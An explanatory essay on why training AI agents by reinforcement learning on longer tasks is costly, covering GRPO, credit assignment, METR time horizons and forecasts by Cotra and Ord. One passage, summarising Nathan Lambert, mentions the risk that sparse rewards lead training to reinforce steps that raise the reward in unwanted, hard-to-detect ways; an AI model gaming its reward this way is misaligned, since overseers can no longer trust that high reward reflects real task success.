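# The cost of training AI agents on longer tasks, and the problem of credit assignment

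## How agents are trained on whole tasks, and what "longer" means

An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running commands, editing files and searching the web, and use the results to decide what to do next. One of the main ways developers improve agents is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from grades on its own attempts without needing examples of correct work. An attempt at a school maths problem might be a few thousand words long, while an attempt at a programming project that would take a person weeks can run to many millions of words, and the model may still receive only one grade for the whole attempt.

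Each attempt at a longer task costs more to run, and a single grade at the end gives very little information about which of the thousands of earlier decisions mattered. Researchers call working this out credit assignment.

### One round of training

The model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. An episode is one attempt at a task, and its trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning and actions in that attempt. Running an episode to produce training data is called a rollout.

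*Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, formally describes the agent's situation. The policy receives a request. In each turn it writes some reasoning, takes an action (usually a tool call) and gets an observation from its environment. The next turn starts from the request plus everything that has happened since. After some number of turns the policy gives a final answer, and the whole trajectory receives a reward of 1 or 0. This outcome reward is sparse because no grade arrives before the end.

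For a coding agent, the grader is usually a set of software tests. NVIDIA's *SWE RL Case Study* describes an agent that works inside a container, an isolated copy of a computer system with the project's code in it. When the agent finishes, the training system starts a second copy of the same container, runs the tests on the agent's changes there, and assigns a reward of 1 if the changes are correct. Together AI, a cloud computing company, used much the same rule, and scored code 0 if it failed a single test or if its tests ran past five minutes.

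Training repeats a short cycle. In the version from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper in which the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), it goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of tasks.
2. Take a fixed copy of the current policy and run it G times on each task. The attempts differ because the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed.
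3. Grade every attempt.
4. Turn each grade into an advantage, a number for how much better or worse the attempt did than expected.
5. Adjust the model's weights so that the tokens in better attempts become more probable and the tokens in worse ones less probable.
6. Go back to the first step with the updated policy.

The fifth step is the policy gradient. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product: the probability of each token the model wrote, times the probability of each response from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not depend on the model's weights, so they drop out when one asks how a change in the weights would alter the trajectory's probability. What remains, for one trajectory with advantage A, is

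A × Σ_t ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)

where π(a_t | s_t) is the probability the policy gave to the token a_t after the history s_t, and ∇ is the direction in weight space that raises it fastest. If A is positive the update raises the probability of every token in the trajectory, and if A is negative it lowers them. Nobody has to know why the attempt worked, which is much of the method's appeal. Practical versions also clip the update, so that one batch cannot move the policy very far.

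### How GRPO scores an attempt

"Better than expected" needs an expectation. Proximal policy optimization, an older method that developers had widely used for language models, gets one from a critic, a second network that predicts the final reward from a point partway through the episode. As *DeepSeekMath* points out, the critic is typically about as large as the policy itself, and it is hard to make it accurate at every token when only the last token carries a reward. GRPO does without it and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same task:

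A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of eight attempts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4. If four succeed, each success gets +1 and each failure gets −1.

When GRPO is used to train an agent with an outcome reward, it then gives that one number to every token the model wrote, in every turn, as Yin and colleagues explain. Suppose an agent finds the cause of a bug in turn 10, follows a false lead for forty turns and makes the correct repair in turn 60. The update encourages the false lead as much as the repair. If an attempt fails because of a careless edit, the update discourages any sound diagnosis that came before it as much as the edit itself.

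Giving every action in an episode the same credit can work over enough attempts. An action that really helps will turn up more often in successes than in failures, so misplaced credit will tend to average out. But this may take many attempts, and Yin and colleagues argue that the problem worsens as trajectories lengthen, since one reward has to supervise more turns. One possible solution is to use a critic, which can estimate the outcome before the episode ends.

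### Why rare success starves learning

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all eight succeed. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call these silent groups. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both outcomes, and so teaches something, is

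1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

The second and third terms are the chances that all succeed and that all fail. For groups of 8 and of 64 (the number *DeepSeekMath* used) the formula gives:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 that carry a signal | Groups of 64 that carry a signal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

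Larger groups are more likely to be informative, but each one takes more attempts. At a 1% success rate, trainers need on average about 104 attempts per informative group with groups of 8, and about 135 with groups of 64. Successes still come about once in a hundred attempts whatever the group size, though a larger group is more likely to include two or three of them.

A group of attempts with only one success still provides a training signal, but a poor one. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that GRPO's update for a task points from the average failed attempt towards the average successful one, with a length equal to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That length is greatest when successes and failures are evenly split, and with one success in eight it is still about two thirds of the maximum. But the "average successful attempt" is then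 a single trajectory, including all its detours and accidents. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows formally that when successes are rare, the estimate of what success looks like rests on very few samples, often one, and noise swamps it.

Silent groups are common in practice, even on short problems. When Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 250 competition maths problems, choosing problems at random and making eight attempts at each, 38% of the groups in the first ten updates were silent. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups carried no gradient at the lowest point of training, and the policy almost stopped changing. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard reasoning problems within sixteen tries. The paper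 calls the region of near-zero success the "dead zone".

One standard remedy is to discard the silent groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this, and adding it as the last of several changes raised the model's score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. In Sha and colleagues' runs with this filter, the model generated 8,256 responses on average to get 3,840 for training. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training, because the system usually spends most of its generation time waiting for a few very long responses anyway. That argument is reasonable when a response is at most about 20,000 tokens, as it was there, but less reassuring when each discarded attempt is a day of work by an agent.

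### Three ways to measure a task's length

A "longer" task can mean at least three things: a person would need more time to do it, the agent uses more tokens or turns, or the agent takes more clock time to run. Switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

The best-known figures for task length measure it in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, that the model is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, mostly gets its task lengths by paying skilled people to do the tasks. It then fits a curve for each model, in which the probability of success falls as human time rises, and finds the task length at which that probability is 50%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.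 Each has to be a coherent unit of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The time horizon is therefore a measure of difficulty. METR states that it is neither the length of time an agent can act on its own nor the time the agent spends on the task. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a piece of code in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly, and they have less to look up. Many also code faster. So when a time horizon doubles, the number of tokens in an attempt does not necessarily double.

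Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 minutes to 30, then climbs steadily. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 therefore adds much less difficulty than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A 50% average success rate on tasks near a model's time horizon can include many tasks that the model always passes or always fails, which are uninformative for training. If each task had a 50% success rate, the formula above would make 99% of groups of eight informative. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results only on the rest. If those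 had been training tasks, roughly two thirds of the groups would have been uninformative.

Reinforcement learning theory uses the second measure, tokens or turns. Its horizon, H, is the number of decisions in an episode, which has no fixed relation to METR's time horizon. The third measure, clock time, can diverge from both. An agent that waits an hour for a slow test suite to finish uses hardly any tokens in that time. Training systems have to limit tokens, turns and clock time separately. The coding-agent configuration in NVIDIA's *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)* allows sequences of up to 196,608 tokens, 200 turns per attempt and 3,600 seconds.

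*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built with METR, shows how much the measures can differ on a single task. The agent must rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines almost perfectly in 14 hours, at a cost of $251. Epoch AI believes a human engineer without AI help would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At forty hours a week, that makes the model roughly 6 to 50 times faster, though it may have seen the original program during training. The ratio also varies between tasks. A single run on one of the largest tasks in the benchmark took 19 days and cost $2,600.

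Each measure of length matters for a different part of training. The time a task takes a human roughly predicts how often the model will succeed, and so how many groups of attempts will give no training signal. Tokens determine most of the computing bill, turns determine how many decisions share one grade, and clock time determines how long the training system waits before it can use the result.

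### What one update costs

Together AI trained its coding agent with updates on 64 tasks and 8 attempts at each, running the 512 attempts in parallel containers. An update of this size would use about 5 million tokens at 10,000 tokens per attempt, and 512 million at one million tokens per attempt.

In both cases the trainers get 512 pass-or-fail grades, but that is one grade per 10,000 tokens in the first case and one per million in the second. The problem is worse if the longer tasks are also harder. At a 1% success rate, only about 5 of the 64 groups would contain both a success and a failure, so each informative group would take over 100 million tokens, and most of those groups would contain a single success. At a 50% success rate, each informative group would take about 8 million tokens.

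If every attempt cost the $251 that Epoch AI reports for the bioinformatics toolkit, one update would cost about $129,000, and training takes many updates. A developer running its own model would probably pay less. A count of tokens alone, though, leaves out the environments and the grading. It also understates the computation, because each new token has to attend to a longer history.

None of this has visibly stopped progress so far. METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still described fast improvement in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. But each update becomes less efficient as attempts lengthen, by a factor of a hundred in the example above, before counting any fall in the success rate. Does this limit how long a task AI can learn to do?

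## The argument that longer tasks will slow AI progress

The argument that longer tasks will slow AI progress is older than today's AI agents. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that speeds up economic growth about tenfold. Her estimate depended heavily on how long a model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well, which she called the effective horizon length.

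### Cotra's effective horizon length

In her main scenarios Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training computation = computation per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The middle quantity, the effective horizon length, is measured in "subjective" seconds. A subjective second covers as much thinking or acting as a person does in one second, however fast the computer runs. The number of data points depends on the size of the model, so for a model of a given size, doubling the horizon doubles the cost.

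In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra gave examples of what might count as one data point. For a language model it could be a single word, with feedback on how well the model predicted it. It could also be a ten-minute game of StarCraft, or an hour spent on a hard maths problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. For evolution it is an animal's life, and the feedback is whether the animal reproduced. Cotra expected horizons to lengthen as researchers took on more realistic tasks. In 2015 the usual settings for Atari games trained a model to optimise for roughly the next 7 seconds, and by 2020 the settings for StarCraft and Dota covered 5 to 10 minutes.

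Her report also estimates the cost of training a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a network about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain and an hour of play per data point, and got about $200 million. With one second of play per data point, the same formula would have given about $56,000.

For transformative AI she considered three ranges of horizon, and measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

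| Effective horizon | Middle of the range | Median training computation | Probability Cotra gave it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10^31 FLOP | 20% |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10^34 FLOP | 30% |
| 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10^38 FLOP | 15% |

The remaining 35% went to other scenarios. Cotra took the longest range seriously because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. But she called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, much of it about how far skills learned over seconds carry over to longer tasks. In one simple model, she gave a fixed share of the training data to the shortest skills, the same share of what was left to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon was 4.4 years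 with a share of 20% and 15 minutes with a share of 80%.

Cotra's forecast date depended much less on the horizon than her training estimates did. Her median was around 2050, which now looks much too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress, which Cotra had assumed would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was nearer 200%. The extreme scenarios roughly cancelled out in her weighted average, so keeping only the scenario with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the date. The error in the date is therefore weak evidence about whether long horizons make training expensive. Cotra moved her median to about 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), partly because she saw more potential in short-horizon training than she had before.

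### How much a model can learn from one grade

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made a related argument about current language models in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measured feedback in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

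Before any reinforcement learning (RL), developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which gives it a correct answer to learn from at every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, a model that considered every token equally likely could gain about 16 bits from seeing which one came next. A model that predicted only from how common each token is could gain about 11. Late in pretraining, the model can predict much more from context, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token are left to learn. As a rough check, he divided GPT-4's storage capacity (about 3 × 10^13 bits) by the number of tokens in its training data (about 10^13), which also gives 3.

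In RL on pass-or-fail tasks, the model gets at most one bit of information per episode. Early reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens to solve a competition maths problem, so they gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agents, Ord considered tasks that take people about an hour and a half, which OpenAI's o3 could complete half the time. He guessed that each attempt took about a million output tokens, which would give at most 0.000001 bits per token. By these figures, pretraining offers about 30,000 times as much information per token as RL on the maths problems, and about 3 million times as much as RL on the agent tasks.

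Even one bit is the best case, which requires a success rate of 50%. If the model succeeds with probability p, a grade carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. That is 0.47 bits at a 10% success rate and 0.08 at 1%, because a failure that everyone expected is not very informative.

Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman on what this would mean for an agent that takes a month per attempt: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress." Developers could collect thousands of grades a month by running thousands of projects at once, but they would still pay for a whole project to get each grade.

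Ord notes that his figures are ceilings, and that a model may learn less than the ceiling in either kind of training. Graders can also give partial credit, so a reward can carry more than one bit. A 32-bit number could in principle carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Some bits are also more useful than others. An agent nearly always benefits from knowing whether its work succeeded, but a model gains little from the exact wording of a hasty comment on an internet forum.

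The difference in value seems the most damaging of these caveats. RL had already made models much better at mathematics and programming, even though it supplied a tiny fraction of the information that pretraining did, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much a model will improve. Ord's explanation was that RL teaches narrow skills in great depth. Because RL supplies so little information, he expected models to get better at whatever their developers trained them on, with fewer unplanned gains elsewhere.

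### When episodes lengthen during training

A low rate of information means RL requires a lot of computation, but it does not by itself produce diminishing returns. Even if every bit takes 10,000 times as much computation, ten times the computation still yields ten times as many bits. Returns diminish if episodes get longer as training goes on. Ord has worked out a simple case in which episode length is proportional to the number of episodes run so far.

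Suppose the nth episode is cn tokens long, where c is a constant. Then N episodes take

c(1 + 2 + … + N) ≈ cN²/2 tokens

If every token takes the same amount of computation, the number of episodes grows only with the square root of total computation. With c = 10, the first 1,000 episodes average about 5,000 tokens and use 5 million in all, while the first 10,000 average about 50,000 tokens and use 500 million. The developer therefore gets 10 times as many grades for 100 times the computation.

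If episodes lengthen in proportion to the number run so far, and a model's ability rises with the logarithm of that number, each tenfold increase in computation brings half the improvement it would have brought at a fixed length. DeepSeek's work on its R1 reasoning model gives some support for assuming steady lengthening. Responses grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, without any deliberate effort to lengthen them. Agents' episodes may grow differently. If their length grew with the square of the number run so far, running 10 times as many episodes would take 1,000 times the computation.

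Developers could avoid the problem by holding episodes to a fixed length, but then they would not be training on longer tasks. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that longer tasks take more episodes to learn, which would raise the cost further.

### Starting from a very low base

There is another reason to expect a slowdown, and it would apply even if tasks stayed the same length. Developers increased the computation they spent on RL extremely fast, which they could afford because they had started with so little. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), shows how quickly this advantage runs out. If pretraining costs 1 unit, successive tenfold increases in RL have very different effects on the total bill:

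| RL computation | Total computation | Increase in the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

Ord uses the top row to illustrate the step from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to o3. The middle row starts where RL costs as much as pretraining. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached that point. Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL computation had grown about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

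Ord estimated from OpenAI's published curves for o1 and o3 that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL computation. Letting the model think for 100 times as long has the same effect. Each new GPT generation had taken about 100 times the pretraining computation of the last, and Ord reckoned that an equally large improvement from RL would take about a million times the RL computation. Longer episodes could explain part of that gap, since the square-root rule alone would turn a factor of 100 into 10,000. Ord expected that developers might increase RL by another factor of 10 or 100, after which scaling would no longer be cheap.

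The calculation of the total cost is hard to dispute. The estimate of how much RL a given improvement takes is much less well supported, since it comes mostly from one company's curves on one competition. It also depends on treating RL and longer thinking as substitutes, but RL may raise the level a model can reach however long it thinks. Ord himself credits RL with making much longer reasoning useful.

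### If computation grows more slowly

Once RL is a large part of the bill, developers can scale it up only as fast as they can obtain more computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what a slowdown in computation would do to METR's time horizons. In their model the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, and those need computation too. Time horizons and computation both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this the model gives

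growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of computation

If computation grows half as fast, so do time horizons. Whitfill and his co-authors then use OpenAI's own spending projections, under which growth slows from about 2028. They project that a 50% time horizon of one month will arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the earlier trend implied. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

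The model implies that, for a fixed set of algorithms, a plot of time horizon against training computation should be a straight line on logarithmic scales. The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families fit this fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

The forecast depends more on the assumption that computation, not the supply of researchers, limits progress in algorithms. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result little, since halving the growth of computation then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. But in that version labour has about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research.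 If AI systems greatly increased research labour, time horizons could keep growing quickly even if the growth of computation slowed. The model also has no term for the length of an episode, so its forecast would be the same even if someone solved credit assignment.

### What developers would have to solve

Nathan Lambert, who researches language model training, considered the engineering in *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025), on his site Interconnects. Models in training were then writing 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer to maths and coding problems, and the tasks people hoped to train on next would take 1 million to 100 million. Lambert saw two main bottlenecks.

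One was credit assignment over millions of tokens with a single reward at the end. Lambert thought this might work, but he worried that sparser rewards would make over-optimization more likely, in which training reinforces intermediate steps that raise the reward in unwanted ways that are hard to detect.

The other was learning from out-of-date attempts. Long episodes finish at very different times, and a system that waits for the slowest leaves much of its hardware idle. To run at a reasonable speed, a system has to update the model as results come in, so many results come from older versions of the model. Standard policy gradient methods assume that attempts come from the current version or one very close to it.

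Lambert did not think either problem was hopeless. Researchers had once expected maths and coding models to need process rewards for intermediate steps, but simple outcome rewards worked better. However, RL usually needs many tries at similar problems, often in simulators that run in parallel, and this is harder to arrange as tasks become longer and more realistic. On balance, he was slightly pessimistic.

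He also questioned whether the long-running agents of 2025 showed that the problem was already being solved. OpenAI had said that it trained Deep Research, an agent that can use millions of tokens on one query, on browsing and tool-use tasks with the same methods as o1. Lambert took this to mean that RL had made the model more reliable at the individual tasks within a long piece of work, and that the long runs came from prompting the model and letting it continue. If so, an agent can succeed at a long task without having been trained on a single grade for the whole task.

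A later experiment supports the worry that length itself makes training harder. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) kept the decision rules of a task the same and varied only the number of actions. Training became unstable and collapsed on the longer versions, and grouping actions to shorten the sequence made it stable again. The main model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

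### Patel's question

By April 2026 the slowdown had not appeared, and AI progress was fast and possibly getting faster. That month, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, its host Dwarkesh Patel offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays. The first question on his list was what the argument had missed. He restated both parts of it. An agent may have to do days of work before anyone can grade it, so each unit of computation yields less reward signal. Developers also could not immediately repeat the enormous increase in RL computation that had taken them from GPT-4 to o1 and then o3.

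## The argument that the obstacle can be got around

People who expect AI to keep advancing to longer tasks mostly accept that long attempts are expensive and that a single grade provides little information. But they point out that time horizons kept growing exponentially through 2025 and 2026, faster than in earlier years, even as developers trained agents on longer attempts. If the cost of those attempts were a serious obstacle, growth should have begun to slow. There are several explanations for why it hasn't, and they have different implications for how long the growth can continue.

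### METR's record from 2025 to 2026

METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025 and found that it had doubled about every 7 months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take a person at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 7 months, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

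Some of that change came from the tasks, because METR was re-measuring some of the models. GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%, and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, while the 2019–2025 trend implied a little under 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra (2026), who had joined METR by then, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

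| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

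The last interval is so wide because the suite had few tasks left that the best models could not do. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues' update of 20 November 2026 added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate.

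A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which falls between January's figures of 89 and 131. The tasks and models have changed, so the comparison cannot show whether growth sped up or slowed slightly during 2026. It seems clear that growth has not returned to doubling every 7 months.

### Doubts about the measurements

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found in a reanalysis that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. They do not dispute that growth in time horizons has been exponential, but the flat range complicates the claim that growth sped up after 2023. GPT-4 started near the bottom of that range, so modest gains in ability could carry its successors across it and sharply raise their time horizons.

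Models with time horizons already above 30 minutes give a cleaner test. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the time horizon rose from 1 hour to 5.3 hours in nine months, doubling about every 3.7 months. Two models with wide intervals are weak evidence, but they suggest that the flat range does not explain all of the faster growth.

The human times are also uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January suite and used estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the time horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies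 all the time horizons by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that might matter more. If it did, those people would have finished the hard tasks faster than the people who did the easy ones would have. The hard tasks would then look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be even faster than METR's figures suggest.

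All of this is weak evidence about tasks that take months. The longest tasks Nguyen and Fithian analysed take about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising with human time in the same way beyond that. The next few doublings could come quickly if the curve flattens again, or take much longer if it steepens. METR (2026) similarly notes, as a limitation of the method, that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months involves collaborating with others.

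### Work that needs judgment

METR's older tasks all have clear success criteria that a program can check. The November update also tested work that lacks them. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and in another they scored philosophical arguments. METR's researchers judged none of the designs good enough, and models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

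Other evidence points the same way. METR had already found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when someone judges the work as a whole rather than only by automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of its employees.

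These results are some of the better evidence for the slowdown argument. Reinforcement learning has helped most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. We would expect this pattern if the supply of good grades limits what a model can learn, and METR's main trend would then mostly describe work that is easy to grade. Tasks that take months are more likely to be hard to grade.

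METR's result, though, is stronger evidence that unclear feedback holds models back than that slow feedback does. Scoring a philosophical argument is a short task, but trainers would struggle to teach it even if each attempt took a minute, because they have no reliable way to grade the attempts.

Data from inside AI companies show a bigger gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% reliability on real work at OpenAI and Google with those METR's trend implies for the same models. The METR-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicts.

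Part of that gap may come from the 80% threshold. METR's note on limitations points out that if 2% of the tasks in a benchmark are broken, no model can score above 98%, and every model's 99% time horizon is zero. In the same way, if a fifth of the requests at a company were impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model would have an 80% time horizon. A smaller share would still lower the time horizon and slow its growth. But vague requests are a normal part of people's jobs, so Naam's comparison is a fair reason not to read a one-week time horizon as the ability to do a week of someone's job.

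### More from the same computation

The absence of a slowdown still needs explaining for work that a program can check. Ord's argument assumed that developers would need far more computation to make further progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a reason to doubt this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), where he wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time. For comparison, the median for Cotra's shortest range of horizons was 10^31 operations, though that was for a more capable system.

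Better algorithms can cancel out the cost of longer episodes. If episodes become ten times as long, but a new method needs only a tenth as many to learn the same amount, training costs the same.

Some of the gains may come from fixing mistakes. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, an answer to Patel's question, the blogger Sean Goedecke argues that the efficiency of complex software depends more on blunders than on brilliant ideas. He repeats a story that OpenAI's first attempt at training GPT-4 added up many small values in a 16-bit number format. Such a format keeps only about three significant digits, so a running total that grows by 1 at a time sticks at 2,048. Goedecke thinks that fixing bugs like this could plausibly outweigh the extra cost of training on harder tasks. But a developer can fix each bug only once, so these fixes could sustain a trend only while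 large mistakes remain.

Better algorithms could remain a source of progress for longer, but researchers need computation to test them. Kaplan still calls computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If so, a slowdown in chip supply would also slow algorithmic progress, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, unless AI systems greatly increased research labour.

That may already be happening at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company's capabilities improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as before, and AI's own contribution to the research is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

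Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what such a doubling would require:

1. Capabilities depend on training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If computation grows no faster than before, efficiency has to improve 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Suppose research labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so that progress in algorithms depends on the square root of each. With no extra computation, labour then has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, which is 4 to 9 times.
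3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Cotra guesses, the increase in labour has to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate the real increase at about twelvefold. On this account, the trend can continue even if each unit of RL computation yields less and less, but only while AI's contribution to research keeps growing. If that contribution stayed at tenfold, ideas would keep getting harder to find and the pace would fall back.

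Pretraining has also improved. OpenAI published figures for how well 13 of its models, before any RL, predict a fixed sample of its own code. Log-perplexity (the average surprise per token, where lower is better) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). These gains do not depend on anyone grading a long task. A better starting model should also succeed more often at the start of RL, leaving fewer groups in which every attempt fails.

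It is less clear how much this helps with long tasks. Broader indices of capability show no matching break in trend. On 5 December 2026, METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note. If the hypothesis is right, better prediction is not enough to make a model good at long tasks.

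### Persistence and familiarity with tools

Goedecke also questions whether agents had to become much more intelligent to do longer tasks. Around October 2025, models from OpenAI and Anthropic fairly suddenly became able to complete complex tasks reliably from start to finish. He suggests that the change could have come from better working memory, more practice with the usual tools, or a greater tendency to keep going.

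His example is an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With ten disks, the shortest solution takes 1,023 moves. Goedecke says the failures came from models that worked out how many moves they would need and then stopped without attempting the solution. The same models could easily write a program to solve the puzzle or carry out any short part of the solution correctly.

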